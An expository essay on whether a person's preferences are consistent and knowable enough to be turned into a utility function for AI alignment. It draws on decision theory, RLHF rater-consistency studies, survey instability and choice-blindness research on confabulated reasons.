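# Inconsistent preferences, hypocrisy and after-the-fact justification: what they mean for idealising a person's values

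## What it means to extract and idealise a person's values

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. In one family of proposals, designers or the system itself would gather evidence about what a single person values, correct it for error and conflict, and write the result as a utility function. This is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A machine could then look for whatever leads to high numbers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the wider outlook "preferentist" and regard it as dominant in alignment work, though they reject it.

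Such proposals can work only if a person's preferences are regular enough for a utility function to fit them, and if somebody can find out what those preferences are. In the 1940s, decision theorists established exactly how regular the preferences must be. Whether real people come close to meeting that standard, and whether their choices and words reveal what they value, are questions for psychology.

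### When a utility function fits

Suppose a person choosing a holiday ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. Any three decreasing numbers represent her ranking, whether 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. Since only their order matters, the numbers don't show whether she thinks Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. A machine that books her holidays will need to know this, for example when it must choose between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a Cardiff booking that may fall through and leave her in Amsterdam.

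The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern measured the distances with lotteries, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with these same three cities. We offer her a ticket that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary the probability until she is indifferent between the ticket and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, which is 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The ticket's expected utility (each prize's utility times its probability, added up) is the same, 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

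This only works for someone whose preferences meet four conditions.

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good. Asked about Amsterdam and Bangkok, she always has an answer, even if the answer is "either".
- Transitivity: if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, then she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
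- Continuity: when one option lies between two others, some lottery over the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. Some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, matches Bangkok.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison leaves the comparison as it was. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and a week at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and a week at home.

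Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is some utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to scale and starting point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperature. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok has to be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. A single utility therefore means nothing on its own, and one person's numbers can't be compared with another's without further assumptions. Two people can have identical numbers even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option.

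Each condition has its critics. Many people think that no probability of death, however small, would be worth accepting for $10, which would violate continuity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. The economist Maurice Allais devised a stronger challenge to independence in the 1950s. In one version, a person draws one of 100 tickets. She first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. She then chooses between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets in each paying nothing. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The two choices differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 under either option in the first choice and nothing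 under either option in the second. Independence implies that these tickets should make no difference to her preference, so no utility function over these sums of money fits both answers. Many of the people who answer this way see nothing wrong with it. Anyone extracting their values must therefore decide whether their dislike of giving up a certain gain is a mistake or something they care about.

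### A circular preference

Suppose the traveller has one more preference. She now prefers Cardiff to Bangkok because the journey is short, Bangkok to Amsterdam because it is warm, and Amsterdam to Cardiff because of the museums. Each preference makes sense on its own, but no utility function can represent all three. It would have to give Cardiff a higher number than Bangkok, Bangkok a higher number than Amsterdam, and Amsterdam a higher number than Cardiff, which would make Cardiff's number higher than itself.

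Suppose a traveller prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Bangkok. If she holds a ticket to Cardiff, a travel agent who knows her preferences can charge her £20 to change it for Amsterdam, another £20 to change Amsterdam for Bangkok, and another £20 to change Bangkok for Cardiff. She then has her original ticket and £60 less. Philosophers call this a money pump and use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes two assumptions behind the argument: that she can weigh money together with tickets, and that, however much she has already paid, there is always some sum small enough that she would pay it for the next swap.

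She could avoid this by looking ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that the second swap leads to the third, and so back to Cardiff with less money. So she takes Amsterdam and stops, having paid once for something she does prefer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that this works, but reorders the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The agent first asks for a small fee to confirm her Cardiff ticket. If she refuses, he offers Bangkok in exchange, and if she refuses that too, he offers Amsterdam. She could keep Cardiff for free by refusing everything. But she knows she would accept the last offer, since she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. At the second offer she would be choosing between Bangkok and Amsterdam, and would take Bangkok. Her first choice is therefore between Bangkok and Cardiff less a small fee. She prefers Cardiff even with the fee,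 so she pays for a ticket she already owned, despite having looked ahead correctly at every step.

The argument gives her a reason to drop one of her three circular preferences, but no reason to drop one rather than another. That is the more awkward point for anyone who wants to extract her values, because each choice makes her preferences consistent but puts a different city first. If she drops her preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff, Cardiff comes first. If she drops the one for Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok does. If she drops the one for Bangkok over Amsterdam, Amsterdam does.

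Gaps in a person's preferences are more contested than circles. Suppose she cannot rank Cardiff and Bangkok, and £20 either way does not settle it. She might swap Cardiff for Bangkok, then Bangkok for Cardiff less £20, and end up worse off than if she had made neither swap. But her preferences don't compel her to make either swap, and Gustafsson needs extra principles to show that the first swap would be irrational. One is that the rationality of a choice now cannot depend on what she will in fact choose later. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree. They argue that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, and they prefer to represent people's preferences in ways that allow gaps. This seems the more natural way to treat someone who has never made up her mind, though it gives up the single number that a machine could maximise.

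### Four kinds of evidence

Economists have trusted people's choices more than any other evidence of their preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, and a preference inferred from choice is still called a revealed preference. Under his definition preferences are automatically complete, meaning that they cover every pair of options, because a person who has to choose always picks something. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, so the choice is only fallible evidence of the preference. To use that evidence, an observer must assume that the person would choose the same way next week and that her mistakes are random. Machine learning researchers usually make these assumptions through a rule called Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice rises with its expected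 utility and one parameter sets how noisy the chooser is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's errors follow patterns, such as responding to how options are framed and giving losses more weight than gains. Worse, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which part of a choice reflects the person's values and which part is error.

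Asking her what she prefers is easier, and it can cover outcomes she will never face. Her answer is a stated preference. The observer has to assume that she would have given the same answer if the wording, the previous question, her mood or her appetite had been different. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that systems that learn from human rewards usually assume preferences are static, complete and independent of context. They doubt all three assumptions, arguing that people construct many preferences out of more basic reasons and values.

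If they are right, the reasons a person gives should be more informative than the choice alone. Someone who picks Cardiff "because it is near the sea" has also given evidence of how she would judge Brighton, which is also by the sea, and a machine could generalise from that. But the inference holds only if being near the sea actually caused her choice, and she may be sincerely mistaken about that.

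The last kind of evidence is the meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Our traveller may wish she cared less about how her holiday looks to her colleagues. Designers find such wishes attractive because they can use them to settle conflicts on the person's authority rather than their own. In doing so, they assume that her standards are sincere, meaning that she would hold herself to them even when that was to her disadvantage, and not just use them to judge other people.

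Psychologists can test all four assumptions experimentally. They can ask a person the same question twice, secretly swap the option she picked and ask her to explain her choice, have her judge the same act in herself and in a stranger, or question her before and after lunch.

### From ratings to a reward model

One widely used method of extraction, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies almost wholly on stated preferences. Developers show a rater two answers, A and B, to the same request and record which one she prefers. They then train a reward model, a second AI model that takes in an answer and outputs a number r, the answer's reward. The Bradley–Terry formula links rewards to ratings: P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with its noise parameter set to 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula gives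 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so raters are expected to prefer A about 73 times in 100. The developers adjust the reward model until its rewards make the recorded ratings as probable as possible, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that earn a high reward.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Like a utility scale, the rewards have no natural zero. The formula also can't represent circular preferences. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 73 to 27. To match these ratings, each of the three differences would have to be 1, but the differences around the circle must add up to 0. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50 to 50 for every pair, which represents a strong and regular pattern in the ratings as indifference.

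### Idealisation

Idealisation means replacing a person's present preferences with those she would have after some specified improvement, such as learning more, reflecting for longer or resolving contradictions. The aim is to serve what she would then want, without replacing her values with someone else's.

People want to idealise preferences because present preferences contain mistakes, and a machine that followed them literally would act on the mistakes too. The traveller may ask for Bangkok because she believes the rains are over. If they are not, a good assistant will tell her, and correcting her is consistent with her values because she wanted dry weather all along. Her circular preferences among three cities are different, because she is not missing any fact about the cities and has to give up something she now prefers. Her wish to impress her colleagues is different again, since she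 would have to side with one part of herself against another. Philosophers disagree about which improvements should count in cases like the last two.

The same difficulty arises where she has no preference yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes gaps that can be filled in exactly one way, gaps that can be filled in several ways, and gaps that cannot be filled. After an evening reading guidebooks, she may find that she preferred Cardiff to Amsterdam all along. Or her preference may depend on which guidebook she opens first, in which case reflection creates the preference rather than revealing it. She may also be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, however long she thinks. A procedure that must produce a utility function has to rank the options in all three cases, but only in the first did she have that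 ranking before the procedure began.

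## How much answers change when the same question is asked again

A traveller who picks Cardiff over Bangkok on Monday may pick Bangkok on Thursday, though neither city has changed. She may steadily prefer Cardiff and have chosen Bangkok by mistake. Thursday's question may have been worded differently, for example with the price first. Or she may have no preference and have answered only because someone asked. A designer who wants to extract her values should treat these cases differently, and the obvious way to tell them apart is to ask her many more times.

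Suppose she has a steady preference and makes random errors, as in the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward difference of 1. She then picks Cardiff 73% of the time, and any two of her answers have a 39% chance of contradicting each other (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Averaging works well here, because Cardiff will almost certainly come out ahead if she is asked 100 times, and we can estimate the strength of her preference from the size of its lead.

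Averaging repeated answers does not remove an effect of wording. If hearing the price first leads her to choose Bangkok, she will keep choosing it whenever the price comes first, and 100 repetitions will give a precise estimate of an answer that holds only for that wording. The designer can detect the effect only by varying the wording. If he then averages over the wordings, the result depends on how often he used each one.

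If she has no preference because she cannot rank the cities, her answers may split about evenly, as they might if she were indifferent. Taking £20 off the price of one trip can distinguish the two cases, because an indifferent person will choose the cheaper trip, while someone who cannot rank the cities may stay as divided as before. She may also fall into a habit, such as always naming the city she heard first, and her answers will then look steady until someone reverses the order.

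### Preferences that depend on how one asks

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people can choose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the one they turned down. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of £10 and another a 10% chance of £90, and both pay nothing otherwise. Each is worth £9 on average. In a direct choice, someone may well take the likely £10. Asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, the same person may say £8 for the likely one and £15 for the long shot. A common explanation is that because a price is a sum of money, setting one draws her attention to the £90, whereas choosing draws it to the chance of winning.

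Psychologists call this a preference reversal. If she would buy at those prices as well as sell, a dealer could sell her the long shot for £15, swap it for the likely bet, which she prefers, and buy that back for £8. Asking again doesn't show which bet she really prefers, because she may choose the likely bet and put the higher price on the long shot every time.

Wording alone can have a similar effect. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain programme. Other people read the same problem with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people will die for certain, and under the second there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a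 two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Most of this group chose the second programme.

Because different people read the two versions, the experiment shows only the net change. If 60% of one group approve of an act under one wording and 50% of another group approve under a second, the wording might change the answers of as few as 10% of people, or as many as 90% if most of the changes cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that all earlier experiments on moral framing compared separate groups in this way. They gave both versions to the same people for four kinds of moral framing, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

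Slovic's explanation (1995) was that people often have no complete ranking for a question to reveal, so they construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations are then salient. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed a single model of this kind to explain both the effects of questionnaire wording and why survey answers change over time. On this view, what a person cares about may be quite stable. The person with the two bets does care about the size of the prize and her chance of winning it, but she has never settled how much each should count, and she weighs them differently depending on the form of the question. An idealisation procedure would have to choose the weights, because more data of the same sort would not supply them.

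### Circular preferences or changing ones

Someone who once chose Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam and Amsterdam over Cardiff might only have made a mistake. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky tried to rule this out by asking the same questions repeatedly. He devised a series of five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before. A person who ignores small differences in the odds will choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but will notice the odds when comparing the first gamble with the last and choose the last, making her preferences circular. Each participant saw all ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between, and had to pick one gamble every time. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it most of the time. By that measure, some people's preferences were circular,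 and most researchers came to accept that people violate transitivity.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that the choices a person makes most often can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) even if their preferences are consistent on each occasion. In their example, an academic meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever meeting place is nearer.

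| Day | Nearest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Her totals form a cycle, although she has a clear ranking every day.

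Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether any mixture of consistent rankings could have produced a person's choices. Such a mixture must satisfy P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1. If someone picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, she must hold both preferences at least 80% of the time, and whenever she holds both she must also prefer A to C. If she picks A over C only 70% of the time, the sum is 1.1 and no such mixture fits. The academic passes, with a sum of exactly 1. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to many sets of human and animal choices, including some from experiments designed to produce circles, violations were about as rare as one would expect by chance.

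Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, notes that their test assumes a person draws a ranking at random for each new choice. He contrasts this with the assumption that she keeps one set of preferences throughout a block of questions and sometimes makes errors in reporting it. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's experiment and found many people whose majority choices formed circles of the kind their own model predicts. The academic's majority choices form a circle too, so this finding doesn't refute Regenwetter and colleagues, but it suggests that the circles come from the way people compare gambles, which a mixture of rankings doesn't explain.

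Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right, their result should only partly reassure someone who wants a single utility function, because a mixture contains several rankings. The academic is an easy case because all her rankings serve one aim, a short walk, which anyone who knows where she teaches can work out. But if a person's ranking changes with her mood, or with something nobody recorded, the observer has several rankings and no reason to pick one.

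### The same question days or weeks later

Public opinion surveys provide the largest samples of repeated answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI simulations of 1,052 American adults from interviews and questionnaires. As a benchmark for the simulations, they had the same people repeat everything except the interview two weeks later. On questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3% of the time, and the best simulation that had not trained on other people's answers to the same questions was right 72.8% of the time. Personality trait scores were far steadier, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two sessions. In games played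 for real money, second choices differed from first ones by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Predictions of a person's answers could be more accurate than 79.5%. Suppose someone reports her real view on a yes/no question 89% of the time. Her answers on two occasions will match only about 80% of the time, but a machine that always predicted her real view would match her answer 89% of the time on each occasion. This is good news for extraction if she has a real view.

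The same 80% could also come from a population in which 60% of people never change their answer and the other 40% toss a coin. The political scientist Philip Converse gave an explanation of this sort in 1964. According to *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), he found that many people's answers to the same political question months apart were close to random, which suggested that they had no attitude to measure. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

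Even a third round of questions would not distinguish random error from coin-tossing, because about 70% of people in each of these populations would give the same answer all three times. Ten rounds would distinguish them, because about 31% of people would never change their answer if everyone made occasional errors, compared with 60% if all the changes came from coin-tossers. *Measuring Issue Preferences*, an article Cambridge University Press put online in 2017, gives the reliance on three-round data as one reason political scientists had argued over the two explanations for more than 20 years without settling on one.

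Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, use evidence from 59 surveys to argue that people have stable preferences but make errors in reporting them. They report that for at least 75 years about a quarter of respondents have given different answers when asked the same question twice, and they reject both missing preferences and badly designed questions as the explanation. The trade publication PPC Land puts their figure for questions repeated within a single survey at about 23%, and says that neither better wording nor stricter screening of respondents lowered it much. Park and colleagues found a similar rate of change after two weeks, though with other questions. If so much of the change appears within one sitting, little of it can come from people gradually changing their minds.

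Moral judgements also change when people are asked again. In 2023 Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, in six different dilemmas, and asked them again about a week later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 8% and 20% of participants switched sides, depending on the dilemma. An idealisation procedure ought to welcome changes of mind that come from reflection. But when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked a third time, the people who had changed before were more likely than others to change again, and people who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind accounted for only about a sixth of the changed ratings.

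Boerstler and colleagues repeated their questions more often than this. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session, with the patients or their details in a different order. In the larger of two studies, which analysed answers from 52 people, each of these six appeared twice per session. Participants chose the patient they usually chose more than 99% of the time in three easy cases, where nearly everybody agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial ones. In one controversial case, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three.

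Figures of 86% to 88% suggest more consistency than the survey results, but they measure how often a person makes her usual choice, not how often two of her choices match. A person who picks her usual patient 86% of the time will make the same choice on any two occasions only about 76% of the time.

Over the ten sessions, only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six cases. Almost everyone was stable on the easy cases and less so on close calls, so people don't divide neatly into those with firm views and those who answer at random. Boerstler and colleagues used all of each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact about a patient. People were less stable when the two patients scored nearly the same on those weights (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because on the controversial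 cases people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. In one case they took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for their usual answer.

This is roughly what the random-error account predicts, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to average the errors away. Another result from the same study is less encouraging. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of the pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 choices per session, but models of simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error agreed on 88.6%.

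*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also tracked which facts each person relied on. People whose answers were comparatively stable tended to rely increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have been working out what they thought. A designer should trust their early answers in the first case and their late answers in the second, so neither explanation supports averaging them.

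AI models trained on a person's earlier choices made more errors when that person's answers and decision rules were both less stable than the median. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for people who were stable in both respects, and in most tests it rose over time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why a person changed, and that designers should also collect the person's reasons. That would help if the reasons were accurate, but people will also explain choices they never made.

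### Ratings that train AI models

Kidney allocation is an unusual task, and the participants' decisions did not affect real patients. The ratings that developers use in RLHF matter more directly to AI. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two collections of these ratings. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, they rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

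| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rate per person | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 points |

The median shows that contradictions are not confined to a few careless raters. In PRISM it is much higher than the overall rate, so people with many pairs must have been more consistent than people with few. A single contradiction also gives a high rate to someone with only two or three pairs. The PRISM mean is hard to reconcile with the rest of the row. If four pairs in five differ by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth must differ by almost 60 on average to produce a mean of 23.7.

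The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by many people, and in four of them one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a gap between the ratings may be correct. The other three pairs are a better test because both prompts mean the same thing. In those pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in other words.

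To find out what caused the contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person had rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same chatbot more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes. In one of these, a person typed "Hello", received a polite greeting, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed another 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater might see as balanced or as evasive. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and only one seemed to be a real but unsettled preference.

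These proportions are rough because they come from only 44 cases. The classification also depends partly on content. A contradiction counts as a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, and as a constructed preference when the content raises real considerations that conflict. We would therefore expect contradictions over generic content to be non-attitudes, as all of them were. The person who rated the greeting might have had some reason for each score, such as that it was dull or that nothing was wrong with it, but no reward model could learn much about her values from the three scores together.

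Ghafouri and colleagues argue that contradictions bias the ratings, so even a large sample would not cancel them out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be more harmful, by 13.19 points on average. Part of this link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Still, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, so a decision about whose ratings to trust can change what a model learns to refuse. The reversals don't show which verdict is right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

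Inattention probably explains some of the contradictions, including one in which a person gave ratings of 47 and then 1 to a chatbot that had only repeated her prompt. But the longer response times in the kidney study suggest that it doesn't explain most contradictions on hard questions. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that the contradictions vary with wording and content, which carelessness alone would not explain. Demographics, ideology and other personal characteristics predicted almost none of the variation, so developers could not easily screen out unreliable raters in advance.

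Another objection is that statisticians can already handle errors like these by giving each rater and each item its own parameters in the noise model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that a developer can reasonably treat someone's picking answer A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference for A. But they reply that a single noise model treats different cases alike, because a non-attitude contains no information to recover, whereas a constructed preference contains information that holds only under a particular framing. This seems right, though a sufficiently detailed model could include an effect of wording. Somebody would still have to specify that wording ought not to matter. And if the 75% comes from three phrasings that favour A and one that favours B, a fifth phrasing could change it to 80% or 60%.

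## Giving reasons for choices one did not make

A designer who sees the traveller pick Cardiff on Monday and Bangkok on Thursday can ask her why, as Keswani and colleagues recommend. If she says she wanted to be near the sea both times, he can check whether she realised on Thursday that the Bangkok hotel was hours from a beach. But she may give him a reason without knowing whether it actually led to her choice.

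This can happen in four steps. She chooses Cardiff, partly because of things she cannot observe. Somebody asks her why. She thinks of a reason that would make sense of the choice. Then she believes it, apparently because thinking of a plausible reason feels much like remembering the real one. Psychologists call the result a confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one chose, felt or acted as one did. Because she is sincere, nobody can catch the error just by listening to her. To detect it, an experimenter has to know more about the choice than she does, either by controlling one of its causes or by asking her to explain a choice she never made.

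### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports experiments in which the researchers controlled what influenced people's choices. In one, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

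In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most of the first group found them attractive and most of the second found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking the teacher had affected how they rated his accent. They said the accent had made them like him less, which reversed cause and effect. A machine that relied on their explanation would infer that they dislike European accents.

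Nisbett and Wilson argue that people work out their reasons much as an observer would, by considering what might plausibly cause such a reaction. They tested this by giving students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Including it made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose version had left it out then read it separately and predicted almost exactly the effect that the first group had reported. If the first group had been able to observe what moved them, they should have been more accurate than students who were only guessing.

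On this account, stated reasons are often true, because the real cause of a choice is often obvious. Someone who picks the cheaper of two similar hotels and says she chose it for the price is probably right. She is likely to be wrong when the cause is something she would not think of, such as which hotel came last on the list.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the experiments don't show how often the reasons people give in everyday life are false. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more than position. Critics soon added that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of their experiments used inappropriate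 statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed one of these experiments, they found clear evidence that people had access to their own mental processes.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal in the stockings case. For example, if being last made the right-hand pair feel finer, a shopper who says "I chose these because they felt finer" has correctly reported her ground for choosing and missed only why they felt finer. A designer could still learn from her that she values fine stockings, but would be mistaken to conclude that this pair was finer than the others.

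The result also holds only for the group as a whole. Some people, and nobody can tell which, would have chosen the right-hand pair wherever it lay, so they were telling the truth when they denied that its position had influenced them.

### Swapping the choice

Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what each person chose. Their inventors presented them as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. According to *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), nearly everybody cited that work but no research programme had carried it on. The first published experiment, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), used a card trick.

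1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces. Behind each photograph he has hidden a copy of the other one.
2. The participant points to the face she finds more attractive.
3. He lowers the photographs to the table and slides the hidden card towards her, covering the one she chose with his sleeve.
4. She picks up the face she rejected, and he asks her why she chose it.

Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of them. Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time. The total was at most 26% including every swap that people identified afterwards, even if they also pointed to unswapped photographs. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but not when the two faces were less alike.

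Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the reasons people gave for swapped faces and the reasons they gave for faces they had really chosen. Some explanations could only have been confabulations, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said she had chosen the face in front of her for its dark hair. Others described the face originally chosen. For example, one person said she had chosen a solemn face because the woman smiled. Many were too general to fit one face better than the other, such as those that mentioned only the woman's nose or personality.

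Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, and the researchers had roughly matched the pairs for attractiveness. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) therefore used moral opinions, asking 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated statements of general principle, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to their original ratings. The experimenter then asked them to read out three statements, two of which were now reversed, and explain their answers.

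Participants caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including those they only said afterwards had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. This figure makes detection look rarer than it was, because it includes people who caught one reversal and missed the other. If people caught each reversal half the time, independently of the other, 75% of them would miss at least one.

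When people missed a reversal, they often argued for the reversed position. Raters who did not know the original answers estimated each speaker's position from a transcript alone, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the reversed ratings. The positions people argued for tended to be about as extreme or moderate as their reversed ratings. In all, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

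### Politeness, weak preferences and covert awareness

Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as the reason people didn't mention the swap. The researchers had asked participants who showed no suspicion whether they would notice if somebody swapped the faces in an experiment like this one. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would, and many were surprised or even disbelieving when they learned what had happened. In the moral survey, participants could object without accusing anyone by saying that they must have misread the question, and many did.

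Results from younger participants make it harder to dismiss the possibility that people notice a swap but don't mention it out of politeness. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of 87 adolescents detected a swap at the time, but more than half reported one in retrospect. The later questions may have influenced some of them, since people who hear that something was wrong can easily believe they had felt it at the time. Others had probably noticed the swap and kept quiet.

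*Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents pupil measurements and behaviour as evidence that people covertly detect some swaps. Its questionnaire offered participants who had noticed a swap but not mentioned it several explanations for their silence, including that they had hesitated to say so, thought they had pressed the wrong key, or did not care. Someone who thinks she pressed the wrong key but defends the result anyway knows that the reason she gives is not hers. She is not confabulating, but a designer should no more rely on her reason than on a confabulated one.

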